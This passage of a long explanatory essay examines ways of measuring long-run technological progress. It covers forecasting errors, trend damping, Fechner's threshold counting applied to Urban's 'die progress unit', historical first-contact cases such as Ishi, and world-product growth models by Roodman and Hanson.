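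The errors grew with distance much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice the predicted size. Farmer and Lafond could explain the difference by assuming that a good or bad year partly carries over into the next. They chose the strength of this effect to match the errors, so the resulting close fit is less impressive. Still, a single simple rule had errors of a fairly predictable size across technologies as different as chemicals and computer memory.

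Solar modules show how wide the margins are. They cost $0.82 per watt in 2013 and had been getting about 10% cheaper every year. If that trend continued, they would cost about $0.15 per watt in 2030. But given the margins from the other technologies, there was about a 5% chance that modules would be no cheaper in 2030 than in 2013. Without the carry-over from year to year, that chance is only about 1%.

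Costs showed no significant tendency to come out above or below forecasts made up to 11 years ahead. Further ahead, technologies improved slightly more slowly than the method had predicted, though few of the records were long enough to test this. Forecasts also got better with more years of past data, at least up to 16. If trends often bent within a decade or so, the older data should have made forecasts worse.

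Selection probably makes the method look more accurate than it is. Farmer and Lafond used the complete record of each technology to decide which ones were improving, which a forecaster at the time could not have done. They dropped nuclear power, among others, because its costs had risen. Yet experts kept underestimating those costs by a factor of about three for several decades. A fairer test would include every technology that seemed to be improving on the day of the forecast, and more of those would presumably fall short of their forecasts.

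The results also concern cost, and Farmer and Lafond suspect that production is more likely than cost to depart from exponential growth. This makes sense, because a market can fill up while the product keeps getting cheaper. Although official forecasts greatly underestimated solar power, Farmer and Lafond's own rough extrapolation was far too high. It suggested that solar energy could provide 20% of the world's energy consumption by 2027. In 2024, solar power supplied about 7% of the world's electricity, and electricity is only part of energy consumption.

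Forecasters might be able to anticipate a bend in costs by tracking production. Under Wright's law, cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles, so costs should fall more slowly once production growth slows. Lafond and others tested this in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017). Forecasts based on production were only slightly more accurate than forecasts based on elapsed time, and the two usually erred in the same direction. This would make sense if production of most of these technologies was growing exponentially, because the two methods would then predict nearly the same costs.

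### Caution or error?

When people see a rising series, they tend to forecast less growth than the trend would give, which is called trend damping. Exponential growth bias is one possible reason, but someone who has watched many trends level off might also lower their forecast deliberately.

Harvey and Reimers (2013) argue in *Trend Damping* that people have learned to expect a slowdown because growth usually does slow. Animal populations, tumours, new words in a language and donations after a disaster all tend to follow S-curves. Forecasting competitions also suggest that trends usually flatten. Gardner and McKenzie compared two versions of a standard statistical forecasting method on 1,001 real series, one that continued the trend in a straight line and one that gradually flattened it. The flattened version was more accurate further ahead, because even a straight line was too steep for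 the average series, and a later comparison on 3,003 series confirmed this.

The same idea works on a logarithmic scale. The quantity that stands at 8 and has been doubling every 10 years would go through 0.9 doublings in the next decade, 0.81 in the one after, and so on. The forecast is then about 43 after 30 years, against 64 for the exponential and 15 for the straight line, which adds the past gain again. After 100 years it is about 465 instead of 8,192. A cautious forecast can therefore be well below the exponential and still far above the straight line.

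Harvey and Reimers ran three experiments to find out what causes damping. Participants saw a graph of 50 past figures, such as a company's sales, and marked where they expected the next eight. Their forecasts were too low for steep curves, but when a curve was levelling off, or a straight line rose only gently, they often forecast too much growth. The high forecasts don't fit one older theory, that people start from the latest figure and don't move far enough away from it, because that would make every forecast of a rising series too low. Participants seemed instead to be pulling each trend towards some typical pace.

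People took part of that pace from the experiment itself, since they gave higher forecasts for the same curve if the other curves they saw were steeper. In the last experiment, more than 1,200 people each saw only one graph, and damping still occurred, as did its opposite to a weaker degree. Harvey and Reimers conclude that people also bring a sense of normal growth from everyday life. In the earlier experiments, people relied more on this sense when the data were noisier, as a sensible forecaster should.

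This is good evidence that damping isn't just poor arithmetic, but the experiments covered very little growth. The steepest curve rose by only about a third over the eight steps participants had to predict, which is less than half a doubling. With so little growth, an exponential is almost a straight line, so these results cannot explain the far larger errors in the epidemic experiments.

Caution cannot explain those errors either, because the researchers had fixed the growth rate. The students in Schonger and Sele's study also guessed far higher when the same epidemic was described by its doubling time instead of its daily percentage growth. If they had been allowing for a slowdown, the wording should have made little difference.

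Caution learned from one subject can also be wrong for another. Someone who has mostly seen sales figures and populations will expect trends to flatten fairly soon, but the cost trends in Farmer and Lafond's records showed no significant slowdown for about a decade. Damping those trends by the usual amount would have made forecasts too pessimistic, even if the forecaster understood exponential growth.

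One would have to ask a forecaster for the growth rates as well as the final level to tell caution from error. Suppose two people both predict that something will triple in ten years. One expects it to grow by 20% every year, which would multiply it by 6.2, so she has ignored compounding. The other expects growth of 20% in the first year, 18% in the next, and so on down to 2% in the tenth. That would multiply it by 2.8, so his forecast is about right on his own assumptions, and the remaining question is whether growth will slow that much.

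## What a time traveller's shock can measure

Distinguishing caution from error requires figures, and Urban's die progress unit has none. It measures progress only by whether a time traveller would die of shock. If that test is faulty, the units could shrink even if progress had been steady.

People's reactions can be a reasonable basis for measurement. The German physicist Gustav Fechner used them in 1860 to measure the sensations of weight and brightness, and his method shows what a unit like Urban's would need.

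### Counting thresholds

Nobody can look inside another person and read off how heavy a weight feels. Fechner instead counted the smallest differences that a person can notice. Suppose someone can just tell a weight of 102 grams from one of 100. That is one step. Ernst Weber had found that the just-noticeable difference is roughly a constant fraction of the weight, so the next step goes from 102 grams to 104.04. If the fraction is w, the number of steps from a weight I₀ to a weight I is

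n = ln(I ÷ I₀) ÷ ln(1 + w).

If each step adds 2%, it takes 35 steps to get from 100 grams to 200, and another 35 to get to 400. Fechner measured sensation by counting these steps, so on his scale each doubling of a weight adds the same amount to how heavy it feels.

Urban's unit has the same structure as Fechner's, with a far larger threshold. If each DPU multiplies the level of technology by a fixed ratio K, the number of DPUs in a rise from L₁ to L₂ is ln(L₂ ÷ L₁) ÷ ln K. Fechner could weigh objects in grams to check whether the noticeable fraction stayed the same. Technology has no comparable measure, so Urban can't check whether a fatal shock requires a fixed ratio, a fixed amount, or something that changed between 12,000 BC and 1750.

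A count of thresholds is a measurement only if the steps are equal, observers agree on where they fall, and they add up.

Even Fechner's steps are probably not equal in the sense he wanted. When the American psychologist S. S. Stevens and others asked people to judge loudness directly, a tone 40 steps above silence seemed much more than twice as loud as one 20 steps above. Urban's steps have two further problems. He never looks for the shortest fatal trip, and his steps consist of very different things, from fire and language to cars and telephones.

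Agreement between readings is even harder to establish. A "noticeable" difference is one that a person detects on some agreed share of trials, often three-quarters, and Fechner could measure it by handing the same person the same weights hundreds of times. Urban needs a new traveller for every step, because the shock that marks a step kills the traveller. Thresholds may also differ greatly between a hunter-gatherer and a man of 1750, or between a London clockmaker and a shepherd who both lived in 1750. And since no traveller exists, every reading so far is the judgement of one person, Urban, in 2015. Researchers could at least test whether historians agree by asking many of them to rate the same imaginary trips, though agreement wouldn't show that the ratings are right.

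Die progress units don't clearly add up. If Urban carried a hunter-gatherer straight from 12,000 BC to 2015, the man would cross two units, but he could die only once, and it is hard to say what a shock of two units would be. Small changes don't add up to a shock either, because shock depends on how suddenly a person meets a change as well as on how big the change is. A woman born in 1880 who lived to 90 saw the arrival of household electricity, cars, aeroplanes, antibiotics, television and the Moon landing. These are a large part of what separates 1750 from 2015, but she had time to get used to them.

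### What the traveller brings along

Alvin Toffler was interested in this suddenness. In *Future Shock* (1970), he used the term for the distress of people who have to absorb too much change in too short a time. These are ordinary people living through their own decades, not time travellers, so a doctor or a survey could in principle look for the condition. A review at Knowledge at Wharton quotes Toffler on "waves of ever accelerating speed and unprecedented impact". The review is of a book by the economist Robert Gordon, who thinks American progress slowed from about 1970, the year *Future Shock* came out. If Gordon is right, people can feel overwhelmed by accelerating change just as it starts to slow down.

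In 1999 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a scale of "future shock levels" for people. It runs from 0, for someone at ease with present-day technology, to 4, for someone at ease with minds vastly beyond human ones. The Foresight Institute's notice *Yudkowsky's Scale of Future Shock Levels* invites readers to find the level they can face with "calm acceptance", and adds that they have probably chosen correctly if lower levels seem boring and higher ones flaky. In *Re*, a message to a mailing list, Yudkowsky (2000) explained that he had meant to measure what no longer shocks a person, but that nearly everyone used the levels to measure what fascinates them. He joked that by his own definition New Agers stood at about minus 3, since pyramids could still impress them.

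Yudkowsky uses reactions to a given technology to measure how easily people are shocked, whereas Urban uses a given person's shock to measure how much technology has changed. A single reaction cannot measure both. If a visitor from the past stays calm, little may have changed, or he may be hard to shock.

A time traveller's shock also depends on what they expected. The economist Paul Krugman recalled, in Boing Boing's *Charlie Stross and Paul Krugman talk science fiction and economics* (2009), that people left the 1964 World's Fair in New York expecting undersea cities and supersonic transport everywhere. Someone who travelled from that fair to 2009 would have found the aeroplanes disappointing. The novelist Charlie Stross replied, in an excerpt in The Rumpus' *Charlie Stross Talks Happy Slapping, Robot Chauffeurs with Paul Krugman* (2009), that there had been immense progress in directions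 people weren't watching, with effects that are not immediately obvious.

Shock partly measures the gap between the world and what the traveller expected. That gap can be large because progress was fast or because it went in an unexpected direction. Unlike most people in 1750, people today have grown up with the idea that technology keeps improving. The same advance should therefore shock a modern traveller less, so Urban's next die progress unit could take longer than the pace of progress alone would suggest.

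A traveller can only be shocked by what he notices. Urban's man of 1750 sees the cars and hears the recorded music, but somebody has to explain nuclear weapons and general relativity to him. Some of the largest changes are nearly invisible from the street. Gordon (2016), in *The end of economic growth*, writes that a newborn American could expect to live to 45 just after the Civil War and to 72 a century later. Krugman (2026), in *Technology and Social Change*, lists contraception among the technologies that changed society, through its effect on women's role. The visitor would see women working in offices without knowing that contraception had contributed to the change.

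### A teenager, a kitchen and an outhouse

Urban also gives a milder example, in which the shock isn't fatal. In the film *Back to the Future*, the teenager Marty McFly travels from 1985 to 1955 and is surprised by how new television is, the price of soda, the slang and the lack of enthusiasm for shrill electric guitar. In the text republished by Gizmodo, Urban argues that a teenager who went from 2015 to 1985 would be much more out of place, in a time before personal computers, the internet and mobile phones. (Personal computers and mobile phones were on sale by 1985, but few people had either.) He concludes that far more changed between 1985 and 2015 than in the previous thirty years.

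In *A reply to Wait But Why on machine superintelligence*, Luke Muehlhauser (2015) warned that this claim is "heavily debated". Muehlhauser, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, broadly agreed with Urban about AI, but he thought the truth of the claim depended on what Urban meant by the rate of advancement. The claim might hold for information technology but fail for most other things, such as energy and transport. He names Gordon, Tyler Cowen and Peter Thiel among those who argue that innovation in general has slowed, and he also names people who dispute their arguments.

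Muehlhauser adds that most of what Urban says does not depend much on this debate. That is true of most of Urban's essay, which is about how machines might come to outthink people. But the debate does matter to his forecast that the next DPU might take a couple of decades, which requires progress to have kept accelerating up to the present.

Krugman's favourite test is the kitchen. He told Stross that someone from 2009 would find a 1950s kitchen a little pokey but would know what to do in it. A person from the 1950s might just manage, unhappily, in a kitchen of 1909, but a person from 1909 would be hopeless in one from 1859. Each step is about fifty years, and each later step brought a smaller change, which is the opposite of Urban's pattern. Krugman thinks the big change in the physical side of life came between 1840 and the 1920s.

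He had reached a similar conclusion in the mid-1990s. Marginal Revolution's *The Kitchen Test* (2011) quotes him as saying that American life had changed immensely more from 1918 to 1957 than it had since. The post also cites the economist Alexander Field, who could find only three kitchen appliances in eight decades that might count as revolutionary: the dishwasher, the waste disposer and the microwave oven. Cowen, who wrote the post, cooked in a 1950s kitchen and was content with it.

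A blogger answered him the same day in *The Office Test* (2011). An office probably had a desk, a telephone, a typewriter and slide rules throughout the period from 1918 to 1957, and by 2011 it had computers, so offices changed more after 1957 than before. The same was true of kitchens in parts of rural Ireland, where homes still had no running water or electricity in the mid-1950s. The kitchen is also a poor place to look for recent change. Krugman wrote in 2026 that AI may have spread faster than any major technology before it, yet a visitor from 2009 could cook dinner in most kitchens today without noticing it.

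Still, the kitchen test has an advantage over the DPU because researchers could run it. They could give people a wood-burning stove and a pump in the yard, ask them to make a meal, and count how many manage. But this would measure skill, and a person can lack the skill to use an old technology without finding it astonishing. Krugman's own example about the future separates the two. According to io9's *Krugman Explains Why Progress Is Slowing Down*, he imagined a trip to a shopping mall thirty years ahead, where the gadgets would astound you but you would still recognise the place as a mall. Urban could accept this description and call the change large, while Krugman calls it small.

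Gordon compares whole homes and has the best data. No American household had electric wiring in 1880. By 1940, nearly every urban home had it, 94% had water and sewer pipes, more than 80% had indoor flush toilets and 56% had refrigerators. He writes that most houses in 1940 were connected to electricity, gas, water, sewage and the telephone, while the house of 1870 had none of these connections. *Is U.S. Economic Growth Over?* (Gordon, 2012) shows what running water replaced, citing an 1880s survey that found the average North Carolina housewife walked 148 miles a year carrying 35 tons of water, or about 190 pounds a day.

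For the period after 1970, Gordon finds fast progress only in entertainment, communication and information technology, on which Americans spent about 7% of GDP in 2014. He supports his ranking with a choice that he has put to several audiences. They can keep running water, indoor toilets and the electronics of 2002, but use nothing invented since. Or they can have everything invented in the following decade and give up running water and toilets. Audiences laugh, because the answer is so obvious. (He admits that he has never tried it on a room of 15-year-olds.)

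The choice is a little unfair. It compares ten years of gadgets with plumbing, one of the most useful things people have ever built, and almost any decade would lose that comparison, including most of those Gordon admires. It also measures how much people would miss an invention, which is different from how much it would surprise them, since even something as useful as a flush toilet takes only a minute to understand.

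The writer Kevin Kelly found people who live with something like the option Gordon's audiences reject. In a post on The Technium, he describes farmhouses in a poor part of Yunnan, in China, that have no running water, grid electricity or toilets, not even outhouses. The farmers and their children all have mobile phones, which they charge from solar panels, and accounts on Chinese social networks. Households therefore don't all go through the same stages of progress in the same order. The farmers don't necessarily value phones above plumbing, since a phone costs far less than pipes and a sewer. A traveller from an American city of 1940 would find these homes far behind his own in sanitation and far ahead in communication.

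### People who crossed a gap

Some real people have encountered much more advanced technology almost overnight. The best known is Ishi, the last of the Yahi people of northern California, who walked out of the hills near Oroville in August 1911, aged about 50. His people lived by hunting, fishing and gathering, with tools of stone and bone. Urban's hunter-gatherer would die of shock on reaching 1750, and Ishi encountered the even more advanced technology of 1911.

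Ishi was certainly terrified at first, but he had other reasons. Settlers had massacred most of the Yahi in the 1860s, and he had spent most of his life hiding from them. His doctor and friend Saxton Pope wrote in a memoir, reprinted as *Hunting With Ishi* (Pope, 1974), that Ishi sat in the town jail waiting for death and refused food and water. According to the popular historian C. W. Ceram, he refused them because he thought his captors were trying to poison him.

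When Ishi lived at the university's anthropology museum in San Francisco, people astonished him more than machines did. Ceram reports in *The Last Stone Age American* that Ishi had known no more than a dozen people for most of his life. At the sea he looked at the crowd on the beach, and at the theatre he watched the audience. Cars and wagons did not startle him. Trains impressed him deeply, though he had heard them from a distance for years and taken them for demons. The tall buildings did not seem special to him because the cliffs at home were higher. According to FoundSF's *Ishi*, when someone showed him an aeroplane, he only asked whether there was a white man up there.

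Small things often pleased him more. *Alfred Kroeber, Professor Anthropology & Ishi* (2011) reproduces what appears to be a press report from Ishi's first week in the city, which describes him as more interested in a tin whistle than in a locomotive, and afraid of the telephone. An online biography, *Ishi*, says he thought electric light and telephones very clever but less intriguing than his penny whistle or a kaleidoscope. He also appreciated matches, because he knew the work they saved. Pope had seen him make fire by twirling one stick on another, which took him just under two minutes.

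Shock depends partly on what a person already knows, which is a problem for any measure based on it. People are more likely to marvel at a skyscraper if they have some idea of how hard it is to build one. Urban's man of 1750 is overwhelmed by a motorway because he knows what a horse can do. Someone from further back may have less to compare the motorway with and may take it as just one more strange thing. If so, shock can fall as the technological distance grows, and we can't reliably use it even to judge which of two gaps is larger.

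Ishi also adapted fast. He took to clothes at once, except for shoes, learned to use saws, files and vises expertly, worked as an assistant janitor, signed his name to cash his wages and soon rode the trolley alone. When his friends proposed an expedition to his old country, he was dismayed and pointed out that they would be giving up the bath, the heating and the chairs. He went in the end, but Pope says he did not want to stay there. Living in the modern world did kill him within five years, because he caught tuberculosis, to which he had no resistance.

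Ishi is an imperfect stand-in for a time traveller. His people had lived near settlers since before he was born, and Ceram mentions their raids on ranches and cowboys' food stores, so Pope overstates his isolation in calling him "absolutely untouched by civilization". Someone with no prior exposure might well have been more shocked. Nearly everything known about Ishi's reactions also comes from his hosts and from reporters, and he knew only five or six hundred words of English, which limited his ability to correct them.

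The New Guinea highlands are a larger case, with less forewarning. In the early 1930s, the Australian gold prospector Michael Leahy and his companions walked into valleys where perhaps a million people lived, unknown to the outside world. Bob Connolly and Robin Anderson interviewed some of those who remembered it for their documentary *First Contact* (1983). Many had taken the white strangers for the returning dead, and some had wept with fear. They watched the newcomers, saw that they relieved themselves like everyone else, and concluded that they were human. They soon began trading food for shells and steel axes. By the 1960s, many highlanders grew coffee for export and voted in national elections.

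These encounters count strongly against a literal reading of the DPU. If a gap of this size killed people through amazement, the highlands should have seen many such deaths. But Urban means the death figuratively, which makes it unclear what observation could count against his claim. If a figurative death is a few days of fear and wonder, many people in the highlands had one, though their reaction was partly about who the strangers were. If it is a lasting inability to cope, Ishi did not have one, even though he crossed more than a full unit.

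Released prisoners have missed shorter periods, closer to the gap in *Back to the Future*. Otis Johnson left prison in New York in 2014 after 44 years, and Al Jazeera filmed him in Times Square the following year. When he saw people walking along with wires in their ears, apparently talking to themselves, he wondered whether everyone had become a secret agent. The video advertisements, the disappearance of payphones and a jar containing both peanut butter and jelly also surprised him. He had stayed in the same country and could have followed some of the changes through visitors and the news, so he was probably less surprised than a real traveller from 1970 would be. His reaction still fits both Urban's account and Krugman's, because nearly everything that surprised him involved communication, and he could still find his way around the shops.

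## Countable measures of long-run progress

Economists and historians have estimated quantities that grow as technology improves, such as output, energy use and the size of cities. Unlike shock, these quantities have units, so anyone can check whether one of them grew by the same factor during each of Urban's die progress units (DPUs). If one did, the DPU would be a rough measure of that quantity's growth.

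### World product since 10,000 BC

Gross world product is the estimated value of everything the world produces in a year. Nobody recorded it for most of history, so economists multiply estimates of population and average income. De Long (1998) used this method to cover a million years in *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C*. David Roodman, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, later built a new series in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020). He took most of his early population figures from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, and most of his incomes from the economic historian Angus Maddison. For 10,000 BC and earlier, he assumed that everyone lived on $400 a year, a bare subsistence income.

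| Year | Population (millions) | Income per person | World product (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC | 4 | $400 | $1.6 |
| AD 1 | 168 | $467 | $78 |
| 1000 | 265 | $453 | $120 |
| 1700 | 603 | $658 | $397 |
| 1820 | 1,042 | $712 | $741 |
| 1950 | 2,528 | $2,104 | $5,318 |
| 2019 | 7,620 | $9,663 | $73,640 |

(All amounts are in 1990 dollars.)

*Hyperbolic growth*, a blog post based on De Long's series, lists how long each doubling of world output took, starting in AD 1. The times fell from about 1,000 years to 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and then 15. The 15-year doubling ended in 1975, and the next took 20 years.

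Until about 1700, nearly all of the growth in the series came from population growth. Economists accept this as a sign of better technology because new farming methods mostly fed more people instead of making each person richer. But the ancient part of the series is therefore a population estimate expressed in dollars.

The population estimates are weak. Roodman adopts error margins of 100% for 10,000 BC and 75% for AD 1. World product tripled in the thousand years after AD 1 if the true figure for that year was half the estimate, but hardly grew if it was one and a half times the estimate. Different series agree fairly well, but mainly because their compilers copied one another. *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), a supplement to the longtermism book *What We Owe the Future*, found only two serious attempts to estimate world economic growth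 over the very long run, De Long's and Maddison's. Maddison relied heavily on McEvedy and Jones for everything before 1500.

Filling the gaps between estimates can also produce false history. Historians think Europeans' incomes rose after the Black Death because fewer people shared the same land. But in Roodman's series, world income per person falls between 1300 and 1400, because he assumed that income and population moved together between the dates for which Maddison gives incomes. Our World in Data's *GDP growth over the very long run*, updated in July 2026, avoids the most speculative estimates by starting in AD 1.

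Modern figures have a different problem in that they undercount new kinds of goods, such as antibiotics, which no amount of money could buy in 1800. De Long roughly corrected for this by multiplying growth between 1800 and 2000 by an extra factor of four. Roodman left out this correction because goods also improved between 800 and 1800, and he had no way to measure by how much.

### Morris's index and the Kardashev scale

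The historian Ian Morris built an index of social development, described in *The Measure of Civilization* (2013), to compare East and West since the end of the Ice Age. It has four components: energy use per person, the size of the largest city, the capacity to make war, and information technology. In each component, the highest level any society had reached by 2000 earns the maximum of 250 points. People in the West each used about 230,000 kilocalories a day in 2000, including food, fuel and everything else, so one energy point represents 920 kilocalories a day.

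| Western score, rounded | Energy | Largest city | War | Information | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14,000 BC | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| AD 1 | 34 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 43 |
| 1900 | 100 | 62 | 5 | 3 | 170 |
| 2000 | 250 | 156 | 250 | 250 | 906 |

The West gained almost six times as many points on Morris's index in the twentieth century as it did between the birth of Christ and 1900. Two-thirds of the twentieth-century gain came from war and information, the components that depend most on Morris's judgement. He decided, for instance, that Western armed forces were 50 times as powerful in 2000 as in 1900, a figure that is hard to defend or refute because the later forces had hydrogen bombs. For the earlier millennia, the index consists almost entirely of energy use and the size of the largest city, which can at least be estimated from archaeological remains.

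The Kardashev scale uses energy alone. The Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed it in 1964 for classifying civilisations that astronomers might detect. His Type I used about as much energy as humanity did at the time, Type II as much as a star gives off, and Type III as much as a galaxy. Carl Sagan later turned the types into a continuous scale,

K = (log₁₀ P − 6) ÷ 10,

where P is the power a civilisation uses, in watts. Type I became 10¹⁶ watts, far above what people use, and every tenfold increase in power adds 0.1. Humanity now uses about 20 trillion watts, which gives K = 0.73. In 1800 it used about 0.65 trillion, mostly from burning wood, for a K of 0.58. Four million foragers using Morris's 4,000 kilocalories a day each would score 0.29. Type I is still about nine doublings away, or a little over 300 years at 2% growth a year.

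Energy use is easier to count than most things, and a unit of energy is the same in every century. But energy use doesn't measure what people get from the energy. An LED bulb gives as much light as an old filament bulb for about a sixth of the electricity, so replacing every filament bulb in the world with an LED would lower measured progress even though people would have just as much light.

### Doublings in a die progress unit

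Counting how many times world product doubled during each of Urban's units can test whether the units correspond to a fixed ratio of progress. Neither Urban nor Roodman made this comparison. The counts below combine Urban's dates with Roodman's figures and assume a constant growth rate between the years for which Roodman gives an estimate. For example, world product grew from $1.56 billion in 12,000 BC to $515 billion in 1750, which is log₂(515 ÷ 1.56), or 8.4, doublings. The table includes the two trips that Urban's travellers survived, because a fixed ratio should also explain why those trips weren't fatal.

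| Trip | Fatal? | Doublings of world product | Of population | Of income per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 112,000 BC to 12,000 BC | yes | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 (assumed) |
| 24,000 BC to 12,000 BC | no | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 (assumed) |
| 12,000 BC to 1750 | yes | 8.4 | 7.6 | 0.8 |
| 1500 to 1750 | no | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| 1750 to 2015 | yes | 7.0 | 3.3 | 3.7 |

World product doubled about eight times in the first of the last two DPUs and about seven times in the second, even though the first was 52 times as long. It doubled far fewer times in either of the harmless trips.

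The earliest DPU does not fit the pattern. World product doubled less than once during it, growing slightly less than on the nonfatal trip from 1500 to 1750. Even starting the trip in 1 million BC gives only five doublings. Reaching seven would take a start around 1.5 million BC, long before most researchers think speech began.

The close match between the other two is also less impressive than it looks, because world product grew so slowly at first that almost any guess for the hunter-gatherer's date would have produced one. A traveller from 4000 BC would have crossed 7.5 doublings by 1750, hardly fewer than one from 12,000 BC. Nearly all the doublings before 1750 came from population growth, while more than half of those since then have come from higher income per person. A traveller would notice the larger population, but presumably not as much as the products of higher income, such as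 cars.

Other measures give less even counts of doublings per DPU. Energy use doubled nine or ten times between 12,000 BC and 1800, and about five times since. Morris's Western score doubled roughly three times up to 1750 and more than four times afterwards. Errors in the data affect the counts less than the choice of measure does. If the figure for 12,000 BC is wrong by a factor of two, the count for the middle DPU changes by one doubling. De Long's correction for new goods would add two doublings to the count for the last DPU.

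World product can also be used to test Urban's forecast that the next DPU will take a "couple decades". World product doubled between 2000 and 2019. If it keeps doubling every 19 years and a fatal shock takes seven doublings, a rule that fits Urban's last two DPUs, the next DPU lasts about 133 years and ends around 2148. Urban's forecast is right only if a fatal shock takes a fixed dollar increase in world product. World product grew by about $64 trillion between 1750 and 2015, and at the recent pace it would grow by that much again in about 19 years. But a fixed increase doesn't fit the DPU before that, because world product grew by only half a trillion dollars between the hunter-gatherer's time and 1750, and Urban thinks the hunter-gatherer brought to 1750 would die too.

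### A series of exponential eras

Economists disagree about why growth accelerated. Robin Hanson thinks world product usually grows exponentially at a steady rate, but on rare occasions a much faster mode of growth takes over. His paper *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000) fitted this idea to a modified version of De Long's series in two ways.

| Era | Doubling time, simple sum | Largest from | Doubling time, flexible version | Largest from |
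|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2 million BC | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BC | 909 years | 4856 BC |
| (no clear meaning) | 58 years | 1730 | | |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 6.3 years | 2020 |

The simple version adds up four exponentials. It needs the 58-year one mainly because the industrial revolution was too gradual for a sum of three. Hanson preferred the flexible version, which combines an old economy x and a new economy y as

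(x^a + y^a)^(1/a).

With a = 1, this is the plain sum. A larger a makes the switch more sudden, and an a close to 0 makes it very slow. The best-fitting a was 2.4 for the switch to farming and 0.094 for the switch to industry. Hanson suggests that farmers competed with hunters for land, while industry and farming complemented each other.

Both versions fit the data with an average error of less than 2%, compared with 10% for the best hyperbola. But each has eight adjustable numbers, and a simple hyperbola has three, so some of their better fit comes from this extra flexibility.

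If the next era speeds up growth as much as earlier ones did, the flexible version implies a world economy that doubles every one to three weeks. *Testing My Growth Model*, a later post on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, gives a looser forecast that within a century or so, the economy will switch in under five years to doubling every month or faster. A problem with this forecast, as with Urban's, is that it rests on a handful of past transitions.

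The first era is the least certain. Hanson used an estimate that half a million people were alive somewhere between 1 million and 500,000 BC. Roodman checked the source's arithmetic and got 9.65 million, which is more than the usual estimate for 10,000 BC. He wrote to Kenneth Weiss, who had published the estimate, and Weiss readily assumed that the mistake was his. The doubling time doesn't change much, though. Roodman's population figures contain five doublings between 1 million BC and 10,000 BC, or one every 198,000 years.

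Both versions of Hanson's model of the industrial era, now a quarter of a century old, overestimate recent growth. In the flexible version, farming and industry contribute equally in 2020, so growth should then be halfway between their separate rates of 0.08% and 11% a year, or about 5.5%. World product grew by 3.6% a year between 2010 and 2019. The simple version's doubling time of 15 years also implies faster growth than this.

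### A curve that reaches infinity

Roodman follows von Foerster in treating the acceleration as continuous. In his equation, the growth rate rises smoothly with the size of the economy y:

dy/dt = s × y^(1+B).

Dividing both sides by y shows that the growth rate is s × y^B. If B is zero, the rate is constant and growth is exponential. If B is positive, a bigger economy grows faster in percentage terms. Roodman's preferred estimate of B is 0.55.

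To see why this reaches infinity, look at y^(−B), which shrinks as y grows. By the chain rule, its rate of change is

−B × y^(−B−1) × dy/dt = −sB,

which is a constant. So y^(−B) falls in a straight line, and a straight line that keeps falling from a positive number hits zero on a definite date. At that moment y is infinite. Starting from a level y₀, this takes y₀^(−B) ÷ (sB) years. If t_c is the date,

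y = (sB × (t_c − t))^(−1/B).

With B = 0.55, each doubling takes 68% as long as the one before. If the first takes 20 years, the next three take about 14, 9 and 6 years, and the total never exceeds about 63 years, however many doublings follow. Von Foerster's population curve has a B close to 1, so each doubling takes about half as long as the last.

*Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020) gives an example of how economic growth could accelerate. An economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, education and technology, and produces one unit of output. If people double the first three inputs, output doubles, because there are now two copies of the same economy. If they double technology too, both copies become twice as productive, because technology consists of ideas, which any number of people can use at once. Output rises to 4. With four times as much to reinvest, people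 can then add four units to each input instead of one. Each input triples, from 2 to 6, and output rises ninefold, to 36.

Roodman added random shocks, so that a plague or a lucky invention could shift the whole path, and hoped that this would make infinity avoidable. But starting from 2019, the fitted model still gives a chance of only about 1 in 10⁶⁹ that world product never explodes. The median explosion date is 2047, and using other stretches of the data moves it to between 2041 and 2073. With data only up to 2000, the median was 2031, so adding nineteen years of data made it sixteen years later.

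That delay reflects the slowdown. The next table compares the growth in Roodman's data with the growth rate from the formula, calculated without the shocks and using his estimates (B = 0.552 and s = 0.000147, with y in billions of dollars).

| Period | Formula's yearly growth at the start | Recorded yearly growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1–1000 | 0.16% | 0.04% |
| 1700–1820 | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| 1870–1913 | 0.7% | 2.1% |
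| 1960–1970 | 2.2% | 5.0% |
| 1980–1990 | 3.5% | 3.1% |
| 2010–2019 | 6.0% | 3.6% |

Roodman tested this more carefully by fitting the model only to the data before each date and simulating what might follow. Actual world product in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of the simulations, and the values for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th percentile. All four values since 1990 were low compared with the simulations. He concludes that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past, which somewhat supports Hanson's view, and that recent growth has been slower and steadier than earlier history would suggest.

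He doesn't think this settles what comes next. Growth has slowed before, as it did in the first millennium, and each time a burst of innovation followed. He also finds steady growth harder to explain than acceleration, because standard economic models produce it only when economists assume technology improves at a fixed rate. He doesn't believe the model's prediction of infinity, because new ideas take time to spread, resources can run out, and people change their behaviour. In one of his simulations, the economy takes off, uses up its natural resources and collapses. He sees the model as a sign that the world economy is unstable, and thinks AI is the most plausible cause of another explosion, if one comes.

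Tom Davidson, a colleague of Roodman's, thinks economists can explain the slowdown. Slate Star Codex's *1960* (2019) describes the feedback behind hyperbolic growth: more people invent more technology, which supports more people. But people in rich countries used their extra income to live better and had fewer children. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* argues that if new ideas get harder to find, the population must grow exponentially just to keep growth exponential. On this view, it is unsurprising that growth has not accelerated since 1880. It could accelerate again if greater output once more led to more researchers.

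We can't tell from the ancient data whether Hanson or Roodman is right. In a comment under *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, a writer who appears to be Roodman admits that the data are so bad that advanced mathematics may offer no more insight than an ordinary argument. He also points out that any curve "fits" if one calls the differences between the curve and the data errors. Roodman tries to improve on this with his shocks, which specify how large the errors should be.

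### Progress since 1970

The best-known evidence that progress has slowed comes from total factor productivity (TFP), which economists work out by subtraction:

TFP growth = output growth − α × capital growth − (1 − α) × labour growth,

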